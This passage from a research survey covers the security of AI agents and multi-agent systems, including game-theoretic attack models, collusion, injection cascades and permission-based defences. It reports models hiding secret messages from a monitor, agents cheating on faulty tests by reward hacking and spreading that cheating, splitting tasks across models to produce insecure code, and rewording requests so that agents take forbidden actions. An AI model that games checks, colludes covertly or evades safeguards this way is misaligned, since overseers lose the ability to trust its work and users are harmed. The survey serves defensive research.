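The ordinary MDP and the partially observable MDP represent none of the five. The decentralised partially observable MDP does not represent them either, because it models teams in which all agents share one reward, so no agent can have opposing aims.

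This is consistent with the derivation above, which turned the attack into an MDP. $M_\alpha$ describes only the attacker's problem, with the victim's policy fixed as part of $T_\alpha$, so it is the right model for finding an attack on one particular victim. A defender who wants to compare different policies for the victim needs the full game, where $\pi_v$ is still a choice.

To cover the missing cases, Standen and colleagues extend the partially observable stochastic game (POSG) in two ways. The *observation-adversarial POSG* adds four elements for each agent $i$. A function $\nu_i$ changes the agent's observation $o_i$, a magnitude $\Delta_i$ limits the change to any single element, a scope $\Sigma_i$ determines which elements change, and a tempo $\Theta_i$ determines when. With $c$ as a fixed threshold, the agent receives

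$$o'_i = \begin{cases} \nu_i\big(o_i, \Delta_i, \Sigma_i(s)\big) & \text{if } \Theta_i(s) \le c, \\ o_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The *action-robust POSG* does the same for actions, but without a scope. Either can represent altered messages, since a message is an action for its sender and part of the observation for its receiver.

Restricting an input attacker's scope lets it reproduce the immediate effect of a seller's action, but not the later consequences. An input attacker whose scope is slot 1 can show the buyer the same two boards as a seller who holds that slot. But if it alters only the buyer's view, the other sellers still see the true board. A real post is visible to everyone, and seller 2 may copy it.

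A co-present attacker can use either of the last two routes in the table. It can send the victim a hostile message, such as an email with hidden instructions. Standen and colleagues expect hostile messages to be easier to defend against than altered ones, because hostile messages don't come from a trusted sender. The attacker can also influence the victim indirectly, through the environment they share. For example, a trader can move the price by placing a large order, and other trading programs will react to the new price without the trader sending them a message.

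They consider indirect effects the most feasible route, since the attacker only needs to act in the environment, but also the hardest to use and the least effective. They judged this rather than measured it. Only two of the papers in their survey studied hostile messages, and they suggest comparing the routes in future research.

### Working backwards from an observation

Instead of searching for a harmful sequence of actions by trial and error, an attacker can first decide what the victim should see and then work out how to make it happen. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), at the MITRE Corporation and the US National Security Agency, describe such an attack on agents that defend computer networks. Their defender observes the number of file transfers, web requests, remote logins and failures on each machine. To falsify these numbers directly, an attacker would have to tamper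 with logs and network traffic, which cryptographic methods can prevent. But an attacker who already controls a few machines can change the numbers by making those machines transfer files or open remote connections, which the logs will record accurately.

The attacker has two problems to solve. It first looks for an observation $\hat o$ that would push the defender's decisions in a useful direction, and can borrow methods from research on input attacks for this purpose. It then looks for permitted actions that are likely to produce $\hat o$. Molina-Markham and colleagues treat this as a problem of statistical inference. They describe the network as a program with random elements, and a run $x$ of that program is one possible course of events. The attacker wants the runs that best explain the target observation:

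$$p(x \mid \hat o) \propto p(\hat o \mid x)\, p(x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is how likely a run is under the program, and $p(\hat o \mid x)$ is how likely that run is to produce the target. Probabilistic programming software can approximate the answer.

The second problem may have no solution. On the seller board, no action in slot 1 produces an empty board once seller 2 has posted. On a network, an intruder can add file transfers but cannot undo those of legitimate users, although it can make programs fail on the machines it controls. So the attacker may be unable to produce the observation that would mislead the defender most, and the closest one it can produce may be harmless. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it tries only actions that the attacker can take.

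Molina-Markham and colleagues tested the general threat on a simulated network of ten machines. The defender could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network, and the attacker tried to steal a sensitive file. Against an attacker that followed known techniques, the best-trained defender learned to let it "steal" a fake file in a decoy network. When the attacker also imitated the actions of normal users, it stole the real file most of the time, and the defender never learned a suitable policy. This defender was still in training, so the attacker was corrupting what it learned rather than exploiting a fixed policy. The experiment shows that imitating ordinary activity can be harmful, but not how well the two-step method works against a defender that has finished training.

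### Security games

Long before researchers attacked neural networks in this way, security planners had studied attackers who observe a fixed defence and then choose among a limited set of moves. In a *Stackelberg security game*, a defender has a set of targets and too few guards to protect all of them. As Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, define the game, the defender commits to a random schedule that covers each target $t$ with probability $c_t$. The attacker learns these probabilities and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff,

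$$c_t\, U_a^c(t) + (1 - c_t)\, U_a^u(t),$$

where $U_a^c(t)$ is the attacker's payoff if the target is covered and $U_a^u(t)$ the higher payoff if it isn't. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) makes explicit that the attacker observes the probabilities but not where the guards are on the day.

Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals. The defender loses 4 if an attack on terminal A succeeds and 1 if an attack on terminal B succeeds. The attacker gains what the defender loses, and an attack on a guarded terminal achieves nothing. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker strikes B and the defender loses 1. If the patrol instead chooses at random, guarding A 80% of the time and B 20%, the attacker can expect to gain 0.8 at either terminal. The random schedule therefore reduces the defender's expected loss from 1 to 0.8, even though the attacker knows the odds.

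Commitment can even be an advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example, in which each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, the leader plays a, which is better than b whatever the follower does. The follower replies with c, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead visibly commits to playing a and b with equal probability, c and d are equally good for the follower. By convention, the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor by choosing d, and the leader gets 2.5 on average. The result hardly depends on this convention, because a slightly higher probability of b would make the follower strictly prefer d.

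A defender may not know whether an attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games this doesn't matter, because a strategy that is optimal against a watching attacker is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. The result covers games like the one police used at Los Angeles International Airport to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols. It can fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once.

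The US Federal Air Marshals Service and the Coast Guard have also used security games. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that such games have saved the US government more than $100 million. They propose similar games for deciding which training data to audit, how to divide reviewers among areas such as medicine and programming, and which model to use for which task. These games assume that attackers know the auditor's exact policy, which will rarely be true. Kim and colleagues defend the assumption as cautious, arguing that a policy that holds up when some of it leaks will probably also hold up when none of it does.

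A frozen AI agent is a commitment of the same kind. The main difference in form is that a security game usually consists of a single attack, while an attack on an agent can take many steps. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020) covers the multi-step case with a Markov Stackelberg game, in which a defender protects a computer system by repeatedly changing its configuration.

Defenders also differ in what they know. An airport can list its terminals and estimate how much damage an attack on each would do, and an attacker who knows the patrol probabilities can easily find the best target. The developer of a neural-network policy has no list of the situations in which it fails. The attacker has to search for them, and until someone has searched, the developer cannot tell how much damage a best response would do.

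## The attacker as part of a network of agents

Gleave and colleagues' model has one attacker and one victim, and everyone else is part of the environment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that analysis on this scale is too narrow for interacting AI agents, because some threats exist only in the interaction among many of them.

Schroeder de Witt defines a *multi-agent system* as two or more autonomous AI agents that make their own decisions and affect one another, either through messages or by changing a shared environment. The agents may hold private information, pursue their own goals or those of the people they work for, and adapt to what the others do. Unlike older distributed software, they reason flexibly and often communicate in free-form language instead of fixed message formats. *Multi-agent security* is the study of these systems' security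 problems, especially threats that arise or grow through interaction among agents. It also covers defences, the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination, the design of safe protocols and environments, and the effects on people and institutions that deal with the agents.

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) can have any number of players, so it can already represent a network of agents. To find an attack on one victim, analysts fix every policy except the attacker's and treat the fixed policies as part of the transition function. This step is disputed because it leaves out anything the other agents might plan together.

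### Threats that a two-party model misses

Schroeder de Witt lists eleven kinds of threat and calls the list incomplete. Four are especially hard to model as a game between one attacker and one victim: secret collusion, swarm attacks, attacks split among several agents, and cascades.

A coin game shows why collusion is difficult to detect. Three players each show heads or tails at the same time, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them one point. If all three choose at random, everyone breaks even on average, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But if two players follow the same secret list of random coin flips, they always show the same side. The third player then differs from them half the time, whatever it does, and loses an average of one point per round. Each colluder's choices still look random, so an observer who studies the players one by one finds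 nothing unusual. An analyst could treat the colluders as a single player and study a two-player game instead, but would first have to know who is colluding.

Language models can hide such coordination in ordinary text. Schroeder de Witt describes experiments by Motwani and colleagues in which models passed secret messages through small choices of wording while an equally capable model monitored them. Larger models did this better. An obvious defence is to reword every message, but this can also disrupt the agents' work. ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts to build small games. When researchers reworded the agents' messages, it succeeded in only 3 or 4, depending on the method. Some hidden channels remained even after the rewording.

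In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing teams of agents, evaluators tell some agents to favour their own group and give them a private message board. Collusion is *direct* if the group uses the board and gains a measurable advantage, *attempted* if it only uses the board, and *hidden* if it gains an advantage without detectable coordination. Hidden collusion is hard to establish because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a shared model, prompt or information source can make agents act alike even when they aren't colluding.

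In a swarm attack, many weak attackers achieve what none could achieve alone. For example, thousands of machines can send ordinary requests to a website until it fails. Agents with restricted access can also each collect a harmless piece of information, and the pieces together may reveal a secret. Limits on individual accounts don't prevent this if nobody looks at the accounts together.

An attacker can also split a task among agents that each seem safe. Jones and colleagues tested this in 2024 by trying to get two models to produce code with security holes. They used Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model with strict safeguards, and a less capable model, a version of Llama 2 70B without working safeguards. Each model alone produced such code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to Claude and the rest to Llama, the rate rose to 43%. Both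 models are now old, but the method requires only one capable model with safeguards and one weaker model without them.

In a cascade, one failure sets off others. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. Language-model agents can also pass an attack directly to one another. Gu and colleagues showed that a single manipulated image could infect up to a million agents, and that the number of steps needed grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. If every infected agent infects one more at each step, 20 steps are enough to infect a million.

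Peigné and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against cascades in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. One compromised agent spread instructions that could lead to an explosion. Without a defence, the laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs. The researchers then gave each agent a false memory of having refused such an instruction and warned its colleagues. This raised the figure to 90%, and the agents remained just as willing to accept unusual but harmless requests.

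### The frameworks of 2026

Researchers have proposed several frameworks for organising these threats, which differ in their unit of analysis. Yang and colleagues analyse the whole course of an attack: where hostile influence enters, which boundaries between agents it crosses, and what harm results. In one attack they trace, outside content contains a hostile request. Trusted agents relay the request until it reaches one that can run code or send email, and that agent carries it out. Because each step can look legitimate to the agent that takes it, only someone who follows the request from start to finish can see that text from an outsider has gained the authority of a trusted agent.

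*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) also labels boundaries, such as those between two agents or between an agent and a tool, but not the order in which an attack crosses them. The order matters here because the request does its damage by reaching the privileged agent last, after other trusted agents have passed it on.

Yang and colleagues also ask whether the network made any difference to a failure. They distinguish four possibilities, and an evaluator can tell most of them apart by removing the interaction and repeating the test.

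| Type of failure | Without the interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure stays much the same | An agent obeys a hostile email as readily alone as in a team |
| Amplified | The failure is less likely or does less damage | A hostile instruction spreads to agents that never read the email |
| Composition-induced | The failure disappears | Harmless fragments of text form a hostile instruction once an agent combines them |
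| Structurally multi-agent | The question makes no sense, so the evaluator must vary the relation instead | Members of a voting group secretly coordinate |

An attack path in this framework is a sequence of labelled steps without probabilities or payoffs. An analyst can use it to see how an attack succeeded and where a defence could interrupt it, but not to calculate how likely the attack is or predict what the attacker would try next.

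Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) catalogue individual threats in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They used generative AI to search technical descriptions of agent systems for weaknesses, which produced about 1,700 candidates. An expert review left 193 threats in nine categories. They then scored 16 existing security frameworks on every threat, from 1 for minimal guidance to 3 for a specific remedy. The best framework, from the software security organisation OWASP, scored at least 2 on 65.3% of the threats, but 3 on only 14.5%. Guidance was weakest on non-determinism, an agent's tendency to act differently on different runs of the same task.

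An organisation can use these scores to choose a framework and find its gaps. But the percentages depend on how finely the catalogue divides each problem. Data leakage accounts for 34 of the 193 threats and injection for only 7, so a framework could omit injection and lose less than four percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues also score each threat separately, so the scores don't show how one threat can lead to another.

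*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) divides a system into four layers, which it calls the 4C framework. *Core* covers the software an agent runs on and what the agent can access. *Connection* covers how agents communicate and whom they trust. *Cognition* covers how they form beliefs and goals, and *Compliance* covers the laws, policies and approvals that bind them. The paper's running example is a team of agents that responds to security incidents. One agent sorts alerts, another gathers logs, a third makes repairs, and an oversight agent must approve risky steps. An attacker who impersonates the oversight agent exploits a weakness in Connection, even if every agent's software is intact.

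The layers work well as a checklist and show which kinds of expertise a defence needs, from computer security to law. But they overlap. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory is a Core problem, while the mistaken belief it causes is a Cognition problem. Abuadbba and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual and say it still needs metrics, benchmarks and tools.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

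A two-party model requires an attacker, but harm can also spread among agents when nobody intends it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most of the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code that singled out test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

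Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

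Nobody had planted these first cheats. After a cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that the acceptance label acts as permission and the code itself supplies a method. The results support both explanations, since the label had a large effect and many agents copied even rejected cheats.

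A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code, which left 191 agents free to choose. On one problem, the share of free agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

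The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated, so it cannot explain all of the cheating. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had done so, and a follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail is one reason. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

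The timing of a warning also mattered. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. We don't yet know how often such cheating starts and spreads in deployed systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a related pattern in an incident involving OpenAI, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and a swarm of agents. The incident suggests that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies are likely to go wrong in it too. A monitor should therefore run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another model family.

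A hostile agent could start the same process deliberately. It would only need to submit a cheat that passes the faulty test, and any team member can submit code.

### Likelihood and tractability

One objection to the network view is that defenders cannot learn from a longer list of threats which ones to expect. Nguyen and colleagues describe the threats in their catalogue as plausible, not necessarily as confirmed weaknesses in any product. Yang and colleagues likewise caution that a successful laboratory attack does not show that the same failure is common in practice. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender can decide where to send patrols because the model includes a payoff for every target. Defenders cannot set priorities this way from a catalogue that gives neither the frequency of each threat nor the harm it would cause.

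Another objection is that games with many players are hard to solve. Even in a four-step problem with two actions and two observations, each agent has 32,768 possible plans, so two agents have about a billion combinations and three have about 35 trillion.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent, but this guarantee can fail when there are more than two players. In the coin game, random play is an equilibrium strategy for all three players, yet a player who uses it loses a point per round to two colluders. Preparing for the worst from every teammate can also defeat the purpose of a team, because, as Schroeder de Witt notes, the best response to teammates who may be secretly hostile is often to stop cooperating.

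Supporters of the network view can reply that a simpler model has little use if it leaves out the failure. A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and had no reason to expect 94%. Separate tests of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 would not have shown what an attacker could do with both. In the coin game, no test of a single player can reveal the collusion.

A two-party test can still find part of the problem. Showing a model one case in which another agent cheated and the result was accepted exposes the model's weakness. The evaluator needs a larger group to find out how far the cheating spreads, or whether it starts without any agent intending it.

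Researchers have not often tested whether the network itself makes a difference. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. In 21 of them, the failure could also occur with a single agent, but only six of those compared the network with a single agent. When a failure has no single-agent counterpart, researchers can instead keep the same group and change the relation between the agents, but only 12 of the 36 works with such failures did this. Group membership was fixed from the start in 42 of the 44 works. This matters for any defence that tolerates a limited share of hostile members, such as Byzantine fault tolerance, because an attacker who can add agents to an open system can increase the hostile share.

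## Limiting what the agent can do, whoever attacks

Nobody can list every email that might trick an assistant, so engineers who favour confinement design it as if some of its input is always hostile. They restrict the tools it may use, which its developer can list in full.

Rewording a request can turn a failed attack into a successful one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests in which models received the same forbidden request either bluntly or as a step that the user's task supposedly required. With the second wording, GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 100% of trials, up from 28%, and Mistral Large in 46%, up from 3%. In a separate test of 27 models, cheaper models attempted forbidden actions in 60% of trials on average and leading models in only 19%, but an attacker can usually try again.

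Limits on the agent's authority also work whatever the cause of the failure. A hostile web page, a backdoor planted in the model during training and a mistake by the agent can all lead to the same tool call, and a rule against that call blocks it in every case. The developer doesn't have to know whether the attacker altered the agent's inputs, acted as another participant or worked through a chain of other agents.

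An agent without such limits can become a *confused deputy*, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Hardy described this problem in 1988.

### Permissions scoped to a role

*Least privilege* means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) applies this principle to a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output.

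Suppose a company filing contains a hidden instruction for the retrieval agent to run a program. The agent obeys and requests the code tool. The agent's access token covers only document queries, so the gateway in front of the tools refuses the request. The gateway never reads the filing or the agent's reasoning, so the wording of the instruction cannot affect its decision.

In Paul and Nandy's test, this defence stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. But a retrieval agent that cannot run code can still pass on false figures from a poisoned document, and attacks through tool outputs like this still succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 43% before.

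Developers can set narrower limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on which tools an agent sees, whether it may call a tool the current step doesn't need, which recipients or amounts it may specify, how much data a tool returns, and how much authority the agent may pass to another agent.

Choosing the right limit is difficult because an agent may discover new subtasks as it works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that broad permissions include unneeded ones that an attacker can exploit through an injected instruction, while narrow permissions can stop the agent from finishing its task. Users also increase the risk when they leave more decisions to the agent. In banking tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice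 of action open, but 13.9% when the user specified the task fully.

### A check before each tool call

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. If an agent is allowed to issue refunds, the software by default accepts any well-formed amount and destination that the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's servers may apply others that the audit didn't cover.

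Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that runs between the model and its tools. Suppose a shop's agent reads a message claiming that the shop has changed banks, and the model proposes to send future takings to the attacker's account. ScopeGate handles the proposed call as follows:

1. It looks up the tool in the operator's policy and refuses any tool that isn't there. The payout tool is there, so the call passes.
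2. It compares each restricted value with a list of approved values. The only approved account is the shop's own, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the tool never runs.
3. For a payment or refund that had passed so far, it would check that the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. It would then require a trusted transaction key for tools that need one, which limits repeated payments.

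Any error along the way also leads to a refusal. The operator must write the policy without using any model's output, and the agent must not be able to change it. Otherwise the message that corrupted the call could also add the attacker's account to the approved list.

In a test with simulated payments, LangChain's default software made the unauthorised payout, while ScopeGate blocked the same call. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, such as account names with invisible characters. An attacking model then made 40 attempts and was told the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. An earlier version of ScopeGate had allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", so even simple checks can miss cases. Mellafe Zuvic presents the results as evidence that ScopeGate stops these particular attacks, not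 as proof that no bypass exists.

A fixed list of approved values doesn't suit an assistant whose tasks change daily. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that writes a new policy for each task. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model turns the user's request into rules, using only that request and the reviewed tool descriptions. A rule can require a value to come from a specified field of an earlier tool result, such as the total on an invoice. Mellafe Zuvic's standard would exclude this policy because a model wrote it, even though the attacker couldn't have influenced that model through the content the agent reads.

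A language model can also check the agent's calls. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an auditing model sees the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier steps, but not the raw emails or web pages. If the user asked for a summary of the inbox and the agent proposes to forward a message, the auditor rejects the call and explains what the task allows. The agent can then propose one more call, which the system executes without auditing it. Attack success fell to 0.65%, but Ying and colleagues used fixed, hand-written attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

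Checks are harder to apply when one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act only through a command line, where a single command can read a file, install software or contact a server. It adapted two existing defenses: Progent, which compares each command with a list of permitted operations, and CaMeL, which uses only the user's request to set rules for where data may flow. Neither clearly reduced attack success for any of the five models tested. With Progent, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%.

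Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured success. They instructed a judging model to count an agent as compromised if its reasoning showed it had adopted the attacker's goal, and a check on commands can block the harmful action without changing that reasoning. Still, attack success on the same measure fell by 55% and 74% when the researchers used models trained to resist injected instructions. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own command-line versions of the two designs.

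### Records of where data came from

The same action can be legitimate or hostile depending on who asked for it. For example, a user may ask an agent to install a program, or a stranger's file may tell the agent to do so. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks which of these sources a request came from.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a software project, and the project's README file contains an instruction to download another program. When the agent proposes the download, AgentArmor records the user's request, the file's text and the proposed command in a graph whose links show which items depend on earlier ones. It then traces the download address back to the file. If the policy forbids downloads triggered by untrusted text, AgentArmor stops the call. The same command could go ahead if the address had come from the user.

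AgentArmor reduced attack success to 3% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under attack. The hard part is tracing a decision back to the sentence in the prompt that led to it. The language model processes the whole prompt and doesn't record this link, so AgentArmor has to infer it. A wrong inference can allow a hostile tool call or block a legitimate one.

### Signed messages between agents

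Agents that work together also need to verify who sent each message. In Paul and Nandy's system, every message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin, its task and the agents that contributed to it. If an attacker's text imitates an order from the orchestrator to approve every request, the compliance agent quarantines it because it lacks a valid signature.

Paul and Nandy tested 14 kinds of attack with 50 hostile texts each, and tried every defence alone and in combination. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

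| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the agents' prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signed messages | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Checks on text entering or leaving each agent | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Permissions scoped to a role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
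| All four defences | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Each defence is mainly effective against one or two kinds of attack, which is a good reason to combine them. Paul and Nandy report that the combined defences reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain, because the averaging method that gives 31.2% for the first row of their table gives 3.2%, not 4.2%, for the last.

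The system had only six agents and one application. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) are now old, and Paul and Nandy concede that attackers who adapt to the defences may do better.

A signature identifies the sender but doesn't show that the message is true or safe. A compromised agent can sign a harmful message with its own key. The 2.8% figure includes attacks from compromised agents, so signatures alone cannot explain it. The record of each message's origin may have helped, but Paul and Nandy did not test it separately from the signatures.

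### Corroboration and Byzantine fault tolerance

An agent can check a claim against a source that the attacker cannot write to. Suppose an assistant receives an email with a supplier's new bank details. Before paying, it looks up the supplier in the company's own records and asks the contact listed there to confirm the change. The attacker wrote the email but controls neither the records nor the contact. Checking a web page linked from the email would not help, because the attacker could have written that too.

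Several agents can also check one another, but a dishonest agent may tell different agents different things. Computer scientists call this a *Byzantine fault*. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave the fault its name, describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

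Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, cannot reliably coordinate if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 is ordered to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent conflicting orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 did receive an order to retreat and has to obey it for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

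Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received and follows the majority of the three reports he then has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

In general, a group needs at least $3f+1$ participants to tolerate $f$ traitors, so it needs four for one traitor and seven for two. If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge the signatures, they can reach agreement however many traitors there are, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport a loyal commander's order.

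Agreement doesn't make a decision correct, however. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty radar can feed a meaningless reading to every processor in a missile defence system, so they recommend several radars as well as several processors. Similarly, ten agents that all read the same false web page may agree and all be wrong.

The bound holds even if the traitors conspire, but it assumes that no more than $f$ participants fail, and independence helps justify that assumption. Suppose four agents each fail 5% of the time. If they fail independently, two or more fail at once in 1.4% of cases. If they share a model and fail on the same inputs, all four fail at once in 5% of cases, and the group is no safer than one agent. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often models fail together before choosing which ones vote.

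Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

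*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If $N$ voters are each right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between them is $\rho$, the variance of the share of correct votes is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, fifteen voters have the same variance as fewer than two independent voters, so adding more barely helps. These figures describe mistakes made without an attacker. An attacker can look for inputs on which the models fail together, which may make the problem worse.

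Some groups of agents do better than the classical bound. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups solving school mathematics problems still reached consensus when six of the seven agents were malicious. Honest agents can work out the answer to such a problem themselves, whereas a lieutenant in the Byzantine generals problem can't calculate what his commander ordered. The result doesn't contradict the bound, which concerns guaranteed agreement against every possible strategy, not just those tested.

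*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) presents SecMAS, a system that uses agreement between honest agents to choose an answer. Ten agents respond to the same subtask, and at most two are malicious. SecMAS compares each response with the six others closest to it in meaning and picks the response with the highest total similarity to its six. Attack success was close to zero, even when the attacker knew the selection rule and saw every honest response. With the same knowledge, attackers succeeded up to 100% of the time against other ways of combining responses. The security proof assumes that honest responses are very likely to be close to the truth, so its guarantee doesn't hold when the honest agents share a misconception.

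### The cost in completed tasks

An agent with no permissions is safe but useless, so a test of an agent's restrictions should measure how much they reduce its usefulness as well as how many attacks they block. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure the loss of usefulness, which includes wrongly refused actions and extra work for users.

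Task performance fell by an average of 1.45% with AgentVisor and by about 1% with AgentArmor. ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls, but that sample is tiny. A system that wrongly refused one call in five would still have about an 11% chance of passing the same test.

The defences reduced task completion much more on the command line. With Progent, the share of tasks completed fell from 54.0% to 17.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 71.5% to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With the CaMeL-style check, GPT-4o-mini completed 31.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 64.5%. Neither defence clearly reduced attacks in that test.

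Filters that search for hostile text can reduce task completion just as much. In *AutoDojo*, the PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

Paul and Nandy do not report how many tasks the agents completed. Their defences added 4.7% to the running time, and the classifier that looks for instructions wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in a typical workflow, nearly 30% of workflows would contain a false alarm. SecMAS gave results of similar quality to other methods when nobody attacked, but it needs ten agents for each subtask that would otherwise use one.

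### Harm through permitted actions

The main objection to confinement is that an attacker may not need the agent to do anything forbidden. A shopping agent has to be able to buy things, and an attacker can profit by making it buy the wrong thing.

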